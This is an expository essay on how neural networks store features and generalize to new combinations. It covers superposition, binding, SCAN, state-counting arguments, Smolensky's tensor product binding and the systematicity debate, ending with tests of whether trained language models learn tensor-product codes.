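# Compositional Generalization and Storage Capacity in Neural Representations

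## What compositional generalization and storage capacity mean

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose an image classifier's training set contains many red squares and blue circles but no red circles. If the classifier correctly labels the first red circle it is given, it has generalized compositionally. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on black dogs and white cats should be able to handle a black cat.

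Storage capacity is how much a network can hold. The layer that represents the red circle may have a few hundred dimensions, which must also represent fur, wheels, handwriting, sky and thousands of other properties. There are too few dimensions to give each property its own, so the stored items overlap and interfere with one another. This raises the question of whether, and under what conditions, storing more in a network makes it worse at recombining what it holds. The definitions alone don't settle this, because a network that handles combinations through their parts has fewer things to store than one with a separate entry for every combination. Composition can therefore reduce the demand on storage as well as be impaired by it.

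### Features as directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the activation vector, and its length *d* is the layer's number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "written in French". Most work on the subject starts from a picture that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail. Each feature has a direction in the *d*-dimensional space, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

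h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the input, and *m* is the number of features. If "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "circle" has the direction (0, 1), the representation of a red circle is (1, 1), whether or not the training data included one. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

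The formula depends on what counts as a feature, which is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last and admit that it is slightly circular. The definition matters for compositional generalization because "red circle" could be two features present together or a single conjunctive feature, and the network recognises it by composition only in the first case.

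Researchers usually look for features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. In the two-dimensional case above, the weights (1, 0) measure redness. But a probe can succeed even when the layer has no separate feature for the property it detects. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) considers a layer with one neuron for each pairing of colour and shape. A probe can detect red there by adding up the activations of the red-square neuron, the red-circle neuron and so on, although the layer has no separate feature for red. If the training data had contained no red circles, the layer would also have no neuron for them.

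Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* With enough dimensions, a probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input, even from a random, untrained network. In their simulation with two underlying variables, probes recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network once the layer was about 100 units wide. So they also ran the regression in reverse, and found that the two variables explained about 20% of the layer's variance in the untrained network and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights.

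### Superposition, interference and sparsity

A *d*-dimensional space has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. A layer that represents more than *d* features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. (Work on binding also uses the word for adding several vectors into one, but those vectors need not overlap.) Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*, which is how a few hundred dimensions can represent thousands of features.

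*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the effect of this overlap. Three features, which we can call "red", "circle" and "furry", are stored in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The reading for each feature is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. Any two of these directions have an inner product of −½, so a picture with only red in it gives readings of 1 for red and −½ for each of the others. The −½ readings are interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by another stored along an overlapping direction. A ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error and leaves exact readings.

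For a red circle, the two directions add up, and the readings become ½ for red, ½ for circle and −1 for furry, so both parts can still be read at half strength. If all three features are present equally, their vectors cancel. The layer's output is then the same as for a picture with none of them, so no readout of any kind can tell the two pictures apart.

The error depends on *k*, the number of features active at once. Sparsity is the condition that *k* stays small compared with *m*. It often holds, since a feature such as "mentions a dog" is zero for most sentences. In the example, a part on its own is recovered perfectly, and errors appear when parts combine. Training can teach a network to correct for the combinations in its training data, but it gives no direct practice on other combinations.

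Superposition depends on the directions that represent features, so looking at single neurons can be misleading. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles and rotate them by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but their directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Their definition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

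### Binding and systematicity

Representing one red circle on a blank page requires recombination but not binding. Binding means recording which parts belong together, and it becomes a problem once there is a second object. A page with a red square and a blue circle contains the same four features as a page with a blue square and a red circle. If a layer only adds up the directions of the features present, it produces the same vector for both pages.

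Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make this precise with two lists. The feature code records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code records which objects do. The feature code can be worked out from the object code, but not vice versa. In the example, the two objects share neither colour nor shape, so the feature code leaves two possible scenes. If both are equally likely, the feature code lacks exactly one bit of the information needed to identify the scene. They define the binding information in a representation as the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the object code.

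Sentences raise the same difficulty with roles and fillers. A role is a position in a structure, such as subject or object, and a filler is the item that occupies it. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same fillers in swapped roles. Systematicity means that any system that can process one of these sentences can also process the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing inherent in neural networks makes them systematic.

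*From Frege to ChatGPT*, a history of that debate by Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that connects systematicity to storage. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them. Nobody could tell the two apart by their answers on those 100 sentences. Evans's test is to teach a new name in a single sentence and see whether the speaker then understands it with the other predicates. The first speaker also has to store more, and the gap widens quickly as concepts are added. With *c* concepts that each take *v* values, there are *c* × *v* parts but *v* to the power *c* combinations. Ten yes-or-no properties, for example, give 20 parts and 1,024 combinations.

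Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turn Evans's idea into a definition for images. They lay out all the combinations as a grid, fit a readout on some of the cells, and require correct answers on every cell. They acknowledge that the grid leaves out how attributes bind to objects. Researchers disagree about which cells training should include. One earlier study drew a random 70% of the grid, while another required only that every value appear at least once. Success rates under these two rules are not comparable.

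A network can also have a code built from parts and still fail to generalize with it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often went wrong when it appeared as the object. The paper suggests this may happen because a network builds compositional codes only for the pairings of role and filler it has encountered.

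### Three quantities called capacity

"Capacity" has many meanings. Shi and colleagues list seven in research on superposition alone, nearly all about the width of a layer. Three broader quantities are relevant to composition, and the conflict between capacity and composition is different for each.

One meaning of storage capacity is the number of features *m* that a layer with *d* dimensions can represent, given a stated readout and a stated error. This capacity can conflict with compositional generalization because feature directions must lie closer together as *m* grows, and a new combination may activate two that are close. Lu and colleagues therefore hypothesize that models fail on a combination when the directions of its parts are too similar. Uselis and colleagues add a more basic requirement that applies regardless of interference. Every combination needs a region of activation space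 where the readout would give the right answer, and a layer with too few dimensions may not have enough such regions.

Capacity can also mean the number of objects a network can keep distinct at one time. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) studies this with two tasks in which a model receives several items and then a probe item. In the similarity task, the model must pick the item closest to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is one of the items, and the model must pick out which. A code that represents even distantly related items as similar helps with the similarity task, but the same property makes the model confuse neighbouring items in the identification task. This problem depends little on the number of stored features, and even a network with four features would have it if its objects shared them. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive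 Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) calls this the "curse of compositionality". Parts are reusable because many combinations share them, but shared parts interfere with each other when several objects are present together. The paper suggests this as a reason why human working memory holds so little.

The remaining quantity is how many bits of factual information the weights can hold. This is long-term storage, because weights stay fixed after training while activations change with every input. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and calculating how much the trained model shortened a description of those strings. They estimated that GPT-family models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other work uses synthetic biographies. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped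 Language Models* (2025), each biography contains about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing one of these biographies takes about 24 parameters.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, count whole facts instead, in the form (Paris, capital_of, France), and define capacity as the largest set that a model recalls without error. For facts, composition means deriving an answer from stored facts rather than storing it separately. Suppose a network stores that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Oslo. It can answer where Ada's mother was born by joining these two facts, or by looking up a third stored entry. The third entry takes up space and helps with no other question. Joining avoids the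 extra entry, but the network has to retrieve one fact and then use it to find the other. Composition can therefore save capacity, and Basareh and colleagues find that transformers memorize more facts when some follow from others in this way. However, a network may have both facts in its weights and still be unable to join them.

### The SCAN task

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, the standard example of a compositional test, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) traces the systematic testing of neural networks for compositional generalization to this dataset. A network receives a command in simplified English and has to produce the matching sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words: five verbs, the modifiers "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice"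 and "thrice", and the connectives "and" and "after". The outputs use six actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct output.

Researchers test compositional generalization by withholding some commands from training. In the best-known experiment, the network is trained on "jump" only as a command on its own, along with simple and composed commands for the other verbs. It must then carry out all the composed commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". Lake and Baroni made the bare command about a tenth of all training presentations so that the word would be familiar. They concede that this set-up may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.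 The follow-up *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addresses this problem with a test closer to the red circle example, withholding combinations such as "jump around right" whose words have all appeared in other combinations.

Lake and Baroni also split the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and by length, with the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions for training and the 3,920 that need 24 to 48 for testing. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) treats handling greater length and recombining known parts as two of five distinct abilities called compositionality. Here, compositional generalization means only recombining known parts.

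Scoring is by exact match, so one wrong action fails the whole command. A network can therefore score low on long outputs even if it gets nearly every action right. If it got each action right 99% of the time, independently, it would complete only about 62% of the 48-action commands.

Researchers still use SCAN to study transformers, the architecture behind current language models, for instance in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026). SCAN alone requires little storage. It has only thirteen words, and Lake and Baroni tried layers of 25 to 400 units, so a network that fails on "jump twice" probably didn't fail for lack of capacity. To test whether storing more hurts recombination, an experiment has to vary both how much the network stores and which combinations it has seen.

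## The counting argument for a trade-off

One argument that storage and recombination compete requires only counting the states a layer can be in, with no experiment. Olah made it in the 2023 note that also described the probe detecting red in a layer with no feature for red. The note is about distributed representations, which researchers contrast with local ones. *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, defines a local representation as one that uses a separate computing element for each entity. Olah thinks people call a representation "distributed" for two unrelated reasons. It may represent an object through separate features, such as its colour and its shape, which he calls composition, or it may use superposition. He thinks composition and superposition compete for the same supply of states.

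Olah calls the piece informal and warns that it may contain mistakes. He doesn't claim that its distinction is new, and he asks readers for earlier work that draws it. Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, had already sketched the distinction in 2022 by separating "decomposability" from superposition. Papers still use the terms differently. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds rotation as another reason a representation may be distributed, and notes that superposition can occur without distribution when one neuron responds to several features that no other neuron represents.

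### Four codes for coloured shapes

Olah's examples come from Thorpe, who in 1989 devised four ways for on-off neurons to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen items.

The local code uses sixteen neurons, one per item. It can represent any set of objects, since a red circle and a blue square turn on two separate neurons. A linear readout can select any of the 65,536 possible groups of items by adding up the right neurons. Olah's example is a readout that responds to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles, which none of the other codes allows. But if training included no red circles, the red-circle neuron was never active, so later layers have not learned how to respond to it.

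The compositional code needs eight neurons, four for colour and four for shape. A linear readout can select any colour or any shape, and it works for a red circle because it has learned from other red things and other circles. The binding problem returns when the code must represent several objects at once, as Oram (2002) illustrates with a red square and a blue triangle. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, traces the problem to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who considered one group of neurons for a point's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. With two points present, the code doesn't specify which horizontal position belongs with which vertical position.

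The dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, one for each item. These patterns need not reflect the items' parts. Olah notes that a linear probe can't select most colours or shapes from such a code. A colour is a group of four items, and of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns from sixteen, a linear readout with a threshold can isolate only 88. If the patterns are assigned at random, a given colour has about a 5% chance of being readable. The code also fails to represent sets of objects unambiguously. If one object has the pattern 0011 and another 0101, showing both produces 0111, which is the pattern of a third object. The network also can't work out the pattern for an unseen red circle from the patterns for other red items and other circles.

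Thorpe's remaining code mixes the two strategies. Colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another, but each feature is represented by a combination of neurons. In Olah's description, neurons A and B together mean "green", and D and E together mean "square". A readout that adds A and B and requires both to be on will detect green even in a new shape. It can make errors when several colours are present at once. For example, if A and C mean "red" and B and C mean "blue", a green object and a red object together turn on all three neurons, so blue is detected too.

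The savings are easier to see with more colours and shapes. Ten neurons form 45 different pairs, so a mixed code that uses pairs can represent 45 colours with ten neurons and 45 shapes with another ten.

| Code | Neurons for 45 colours and 45 shapes | What a linear readout can select | Two objects at once | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 2,025 | Any group of items | Shown correctly | Not handled |
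| Compositional | 90 | Any colour or shape | Parts correct, pairing lost | Handled |
| Mixed | 20 | Any colour or shape of a single object | Pairing lost, false parts may appear | Handled |
| Dense | 11 | Few colours or shapes | Confused with other items | Not handled |

Thorpe named the codes "local", "semi-local", "semi-distributed" and "highly distributed", as if they lay on a single scale. Olah objects that the compositional and dense codes save neurons in different ways, and that only composition helps with new combinations.

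### Counting the states

A layer that can hold *b* bits, such as one with *b* on-off neurons, has 2ᵇ distinguishable states. If *m* features can each be present or absent regardless of the others, there are 2ᵐ combinations, and each needs its own state, so *m* is at most *b*. If the layer only has to represent one item at a time, it can represent up to 2ᵇ different items, because each needs just one state. Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways to allocate this exponential volume.

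A layer with 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, so it can represent at most that many features if only one is active at a time. If exactly three are active at once, the layer needs a state for every possible trio. With *m* features there are about *m*³/6 trios, so *m* can be at most about 2 × 10¹⁰. With ten active at once the limit is about 4,600 features, and with twenty it is about 275. If all the features combine freely, it is 100.

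This is why sparsity reduces the conflict. According to Olah, features that rarely occur together leave "holes" in the space of combinations, which a network can use to store other features. In the case with three active features, the layer uses no states for combinations of four or more. The number of features can then grow exponentially with the size of the layer, roughly doubling with every three bits added.

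That growth depends on *k*, the number of active features, staying fixed as *m* increases. If each feature is instead active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the number active at once grows with *m*. Each feature then carries about 0.08 bits of information, so 100 bits are enough for about 1,240 features, and doubling the bits only doubles that number. Elhage and colleagues also conclude that the number of features grows in proportion to the size of the layer, using results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

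Which case applies depends on what the layer has to represent. Elhage and colleagues give two examples from neuroscience. Visual neurons that encode spatial frequencies must be able to represent white noise, which contains every frequency at once. Neurons that encode the target of a reaching movement may never need to represent two targets at once, if the targets are too far apart to reach together. A very dense code would therefore work for reaching but not for white noise.

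### What the count leaves out

The count sets an upper limit on how many features the states can distinguish. A network also has to read the features out, and training has to find the code.

A single continuous unit can hold 100 freely combining features. The first feature adds 1 to the activation, the second adds 2, the third adds 4, and so on. Every combination gives a different total, so nothing is lost if the unit is precise enough. But reading the third feature means extracting a binary digit from the total, which no weighted sum can do, and the last feature has to add about 6 × 10²⁹ times as much as the first. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* discusses mathematical constructions of this kind, in which ReLUs extract bits and use them to look up memorized labels. It describes them as probably too pathological for training to produce, because they often need exponentially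 large or small weights. It doesn't rule out that a network that memorizes a lot of patternless data might end up with something like a dense binary code.

Less extreme coding schemes also can't store as many features as they have possible codes. *Sparsey* (2016) describes a memory model whose cells are divided into groups, with one cell active in each group. Ten groups of ten cells have ten billion possible codes, while a local scheme would have 100. The model can't store a separate feature under each code, because codes share cells and activating one partly activates others. The paper estimates, without a derivation, that the codes the model could store and still retrieve with a given accuracy are "probably a vanishingly small fraction" of the total. If this is right, the real advantage of giving up composition is much smaller than the gap between 10³⁰ and 100 suggests.

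A network also stores information in its connection weights. *Common-onset masking simulated with a distributed-code model* makes the usual argument for dense codes, that a binary code can distinguish 1,024 states with ten neurons instead of 1,024 detector neurons. But the rest of the network must still map each of the 1,024 patterns to its meaning, and that mapping takes up space in the weights. If the patterns are arbitrary, the weights need an entry for every item, as Evans's first speaker needed one for every sentence, while a code built from parts needs far fewer entries.

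A bigger problem is that Olah's "composition" requires more than compositional generalization does. His composable features can be present in any number and any mixture. Handling a new red circle requires only that any colour can go with any shape, and each object has one colour and one shape. Four colours and four shapes therefore need sixteen states, which four neurons can represent, with two for the colour (00, 01, 10 or 11) and two for the shape. This code uses as few neurons as the dense one, yet a linear readout with a threshold can identify every colour and shape, even in combinations absent from training.

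The same design works for ten concepts with 1,024 values each, using ten on-off neurons per concept. To detect a value, a readout adds the activations of the neurons that should be on, subtracts those of the neurons that should be off, and responds only when the total is at its maximum. The layer then represents 10,240 features with 100 neurons and has a separate state for every way of choosing one value per concept. It can't represent two values of the same concept at once, as it would have to for two objects. For a single object, then, the number of available states doesn't force a choice between storing many features and handling new combinations. Counting states doesn't show whether gradient descent would find such a code.

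Training could still create a conflict that the count doesn't require. Extra features fit because some combinations never occur, but a network can learn which ones those are only from its training data. Suppose the data contain red things and circles but never a red circle. The network could give "red" and "circle" exactly opposite directions. Whenever one of them is present alone, the reading for the other is negative and a ReLU sets it to zero, so this causes no errors during training. If the network is later shown a red circle, the two directions cancel and it detects neither.

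## Tensor product binding and its cost in dimensions

A layer that represents one object at a time can store many features and still handle new combinations. To represent two objects, or a sentence, it must also record which parts belong together, and doing this exactly takes extra dimensions. The standard method came out of a 1980s dispute over whether neural networks could explain thought.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the systematicity of language as evidence about how the mind represents things. A native speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John", while a tourist with a phrase book might know only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two sentences, and the thoughts they express, consist of the same parts in different positions. They were willing to bet that animals are systematic too,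 so that an animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. One proposal at the time gave a network a separate feature for each pairing of a person and a role, such as "John as lover". They objected that this feature is no more related to "John as beloved" than to "has a handle". A network built this way could represent John as lover but be unable to represent him as beloved, which leaves systematicity unexplained. If a network builds its representations from reusable parts, then in their view it merely implements a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program, and is not a rival theory of the mind.

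Some replies attacked Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument itself. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure. David Chalmers, whose reply Russin and colleagues recount, pointed out that the argument relies on basic properties of all networks, including those that implement symbol systems. If it worked, it would prove that symbol systems aren't systematic either. But a full answer also needs a way to represent "John loves the girl" as a vector. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplied one in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

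### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles with a filler in each. He gives every filler a vector f and every role a vector r, multiplies the two vectors in each pair, and adds up the results:

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which lists every product of one number from f and one from r. For vectors of length two, (a, b) ⊗ (p, q) = (ap, aq, bp, bq).

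For a red square and a blue circle, we can treat the colours as fillers and the shapes as roles. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Then

red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

A blue square and a red circle give (0, 1, 1, 0), so the code distinguishes the two scenes, which would have the same vector if their features were simply added.

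Recovering the filler of a role is called unbinding. The network takes the inner product of some vector u with the first two numbers of s, and then with the last two. To find the colour of the square, it uses u = (1, 0) and gets (1, 0), which is red. In general, u should be the dual vector of the role, which has an inner product of 1 with that role and 0 with every other role in use. Every other term then drops out:

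s · u₁ = f₁(r₁ · u₁) + f₂(r₂ · u₁) + … = f₁

Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proves that recovery is then exact, provided that each role has only one filler. With a red square and a blue square on the page, asking for the colour of the square returns red plus blue. (Binding each feature to an identifier for its object avoids this.)

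The roles don't have to be at right angles, but if they aren't, the network can't read them with the role vectors themselves. Suppose circle is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The scene becomes

s = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

Reading the square with its own vector (1, 0) now gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 of blue. Reading the circle with (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.6, 1), which is blue plus 0.6 of red. Smolensky calls this error the intrusion of one role into another, and for role vectors of equal length, the amount of intrusion is the cosine of the angle between them. Reading with the dual vectors instead, (1, −0.75) for the square and (0, 1.25) for the circle, gives exactly red and blue.

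This correction makes the reading more sensitive to other errors. Both dual vectors have length 1.25, so they can increase noise in s by up to a quarter. If the cosine between the roles were 0.99, the dual vectors would be about seven times as long as the role vectors.

### New pairs and exceptions

The multiplication works the same way for every filler, so a pair that never occurred in training still has a vector. Whether a later layer can use that vector depends on how the network represents the fillers. When red and blue each have their own dimension, as above, the four numbers in s are a local code, so a readout trained without red circles hasn't learned to respond to them.

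Storing more fillers than there are dimensions can allow a linear readout to generalize to a new combination. Suppose three colours share two dimensions, and purple is (1, 1), the sum of the vectors for red and blue. A linear readout is trained to report a circle's colour using only blue circles and purple circles. The vector for a red circle equals the vector for a purple circle minus the vector for a blue circle, so the readout's output for a red circle is purple minus blue, which is red.

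The same linearity limits what a readout can memorize. Smolensky considers the four two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by, with the letters as fillers and the positions as roles. For any choice of vectors, the codes for ax and by have the same sum as the codes for bx and ay, so once a linear readout has learned its outputs for three of the strings, its output for the fourth is fixed. This is useful if the right output follows from the parts, but it prevents the readout from learning an exception. To store an arbitrary output for each string, the layer needs something more, such as a feature for the whole string.

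### What exact binding costs

If filler vectors have d_F components and role vectors have d_R, the code has d_F × d_R components, however many filler-role pairs it sums. Exact unbinding requires d_R to be at least the number of roles, but the number of fillers can exceed d_F. For example, a network could represent 1,000 words by overlapping vectors of length 100 and bind them to six roles in 600 dimensions. Using a separate unit for each word in each role would take 6,000. Unbinding returns the word's exact vector, which the network can then compare with the vectors of the words it knows.

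A network can also use more than d_R roles if it accepts some error. Smolensky estimates this error for role vectors that point in random directions, with each vector also used to read out its own filler. With 100 role dimensions, the average intrusion of one role into another is about 0.08, so the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 role-filler pairs. With 1,000 dimensions, they reach that size at about 41 pairs. He calls the estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of errors that partly cancel. If the errors have random signs, their typical total reaches the size of the correct filler only at about 100 pairs with 100 dimensions and 1,000 pairs with 1,000 dimensions.

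The number of dimensions grows faster when structures contain other structures. One level of roles isn't enough to represent even two short strings at once. The codes for the strings ab and cd add up to the same total as the codes for ad and cb, because the sum records only that a and c came first and b and d second. A layer can keep the strings distinct by binding each string's whole code to a further role, such as "first string". This gives terms of the form f ⊗ r ⊗ r′, and every further level of nesting multiplies the number of dimensions by the width of another role vector.

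If a filler and its roles all have width 10, one level needs 10 × 10 = 100 dimensions, two need 1,000, and five need 10⁶, or a million. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a well-known estimate of this kind in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) reports that he arrived at about ten million nodes for a five-level structure. It describes the total as the product of five widths, which would make each width about 25. If the product instead includes a filler and five roles, as in the calculation above, each width would be about 15.

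Both totals depend heavily on how wide the roles are. Smolensky applies his method to binary trees, where the only roles at each level are left and right. Two roles need only two dimensions, so a tree with all its leaves at depth five takes 10 × 2⁵ = 320 dimensions for fillers of width 10. If leaves can occur at any depth up to five, there are 63 possible positions and the code takes 630 dimensions. The number of dimensions still grows exponentially with depth, as does the number of positions, and reaches about ten million for a tree with all its leaves at depth 20. But for five levels of ordinary grammar, a million dimensions greatly overstates what exact binding needs.

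### Why cheaper schemes are compressions

Smolensky's tensor product is one of many ways to bind a filler to a role. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023) shows that a large class of the others, the bilinear methods, are linear functions of the tensor product. A method is bilinear if binding f + f′ to a role gives the same result as binding each filler separately and adding the results, if scaling a filler scales the result by the same factor, and if both properties also hold for roles.

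This follows from writing f and r as lists of numbers and expanding the binding with the addition rule. The result is a sum of terms, each of which is one number from f times one number from r times a fixed vector set by the method. The products of numbers from f and r are exactly the entries of f ⊗ r, so the method can only take weighted sums of them.

A scheme of this kind with fewer dimensions therefore compresses the tensor product and contains no information that the full product lacks. Multiplying two vectors of length *d* element by element keeps only *d* of the *d*² products. With the vectors of the first example, this turns a red circle into (0, 0), as if nothing were there. Circular convolution, the best-known fixed-width scheme, instead adds the products in groups.

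Qiu also derives how many dimensions error-free reading needs. Suppose a code must bind any of *m* items to any other, and a linear readout must recover the partner of each without error. Then the *m*² pairs need linearly independent vectors, and hence *m*² dimensions, so no scheme that keeps the original width can manage it. The number is *m*ⁿ if a linear detector must give 1 for the correct group of *n* items and 0 for every other group. (Qiu adds that the items' vectors must be at right angles for error-free unbinding. This is too strong, since the tilted circle above is a counterexample, but the bound on dimensions needs only linear independence.)

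Whether a network needs this many dimensions depends on what it must read out. With 100 words and sentences of the form subject, verb, object, a linear detector for every possible sentence needs a million dimensions. Binding each word to one of three roles takes at most 300, and the network can recognise a single sentence by checking separately that each of the three words matches. The larger number matters when a layer holds many sentences at once and the network must identify which subject goes with which object.

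Qiu compares the full tensor product with elementwise multiplication for random vectors of 1s and −1s. Elementwise multiplication uses *d* numbers, and the number of groups it can hold with reliable detection grows in proportion to *d*. The tensor product uses *d*ⁿ numbers and its capacity grows in proportion to *d*ⁿ, so the two methods scale equally well per number stored. The advantage of the tensor product is that unbinding shrinks the unwanted terms, because each one gets multiplied by the small overlap between two random vectors. With elementwise multiplication, the unwanted terms stay at full size.

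The theorem doesn't cover networks that combine fillers and roles nonlinearly, as a layer of ReLUs can. It rules out an exact linear scheme that uses few dimensions, but not a learned nonlinear scheme that works for the structures the network encounters in practice.

### Are the parts really in the vector?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that Smolensky's tensor product code doesn't contain its parts the way a symbol system does. In a symbol system, writing down "John loves the girl" involves writing down "John", so the part is physically there and can have effects. In the tensor product code, the units for the scene above hold the numbers (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8), and no neighbouring pair holds (0, 1), the vector for "blue". If the parts aren't there, they argued, they can't cause anything, and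 the network's behaviour can't depend on them as thought depends on its constituents.

Smolensky replied that the parts can explain what a network does without being separate causes. As Fodor (1997) summarizes this view in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, mental representations are vectors of unit activity that encode classical trees. Smolensky's 1990 paper shows how such a tree can matter to a computation. Applying one fixed matrix to the code for any binary tree returns the code for its left branch. The result depends on which leaves the left branch has, but the network never has to take the tree apart leaf by leaf.

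I find it hard to see what the word "present" adds, because unbinding recovers each part exactly and a later layer can do it with ordinary weights.

 Researchers can test whether behaviour depends on a part by changing that part's contribution to the vector and observing what the network does.

Fodor and McLaughlin also made an argument that Hadley describes as resting on nomological necessity, meaning necessity under the laws that govern a system. They argued that thought has to be systematic, whereas a designer can choose whether to give a network tensor products. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if this analysis were right. He later objected, as Russin and colleagues recount, that the demand is too strong, since a programmer can also write a symbol system that isn't fully systematic. That seems a fair answer to the demand for necessity,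 but it leaves open whether networks that nobody designed to use tensor product codes learn them from data.

### What trained networks learn

Building tensor products into a network can help it generalize systematically. *Systematicity*, a paper that compares simulations with human subjects, reports that standard feedforward and simple recurrent networks generalized less systematically than people did, and that tensor networks overcame this limitation.

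In 2019, McCoy and colleagues introduced a method, which they now call DISCOVER, to test whether ordinary networks learn such codes on their own. They first applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector. Tensor products closely approximated the vectors of networks trained on artificial sequences, but for four models trained on natural sentences, an unordered bag of words did almost as well as tensor products.

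*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* extends the method to current models. Its running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. All ten trained copies reversed every list in a test set of new lists, so their vectors must contain both the letters and the positions. DISCOVER then fits this equation to the vectors:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

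The fitting procedure learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b. The researchers then replaced the network's vector with the equation's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. The network's behaviour changed little, if at all. They report the same for other small networks, including transformers, and for seven language models, among them Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. They studied GPT-OSS most closely, on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

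The fit alone is weaker evidence for tensor products than it looks. Because W can be any matrix, Qiu's theorem implies that the equation can fit every binding method that preserves addition, including those that use fewer dimensions than tensor products. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, it can also fit a network with a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing, the case that Fodor and Pylyshyn compared to "has a handle".

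A further test does show that a word's vectors in different roles are systematically related. The researchers fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the model's vectors well enough when "scientist" was the subject. This combination was new to the equation, but the language model's training data presumably included it many times. The test therefore shows that the model's code has parts, but not that the model would extend the code to pairings absent from its training data.

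The researchers also changed the vectors directly. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In this test, which bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, the bound part did affect behaviour.

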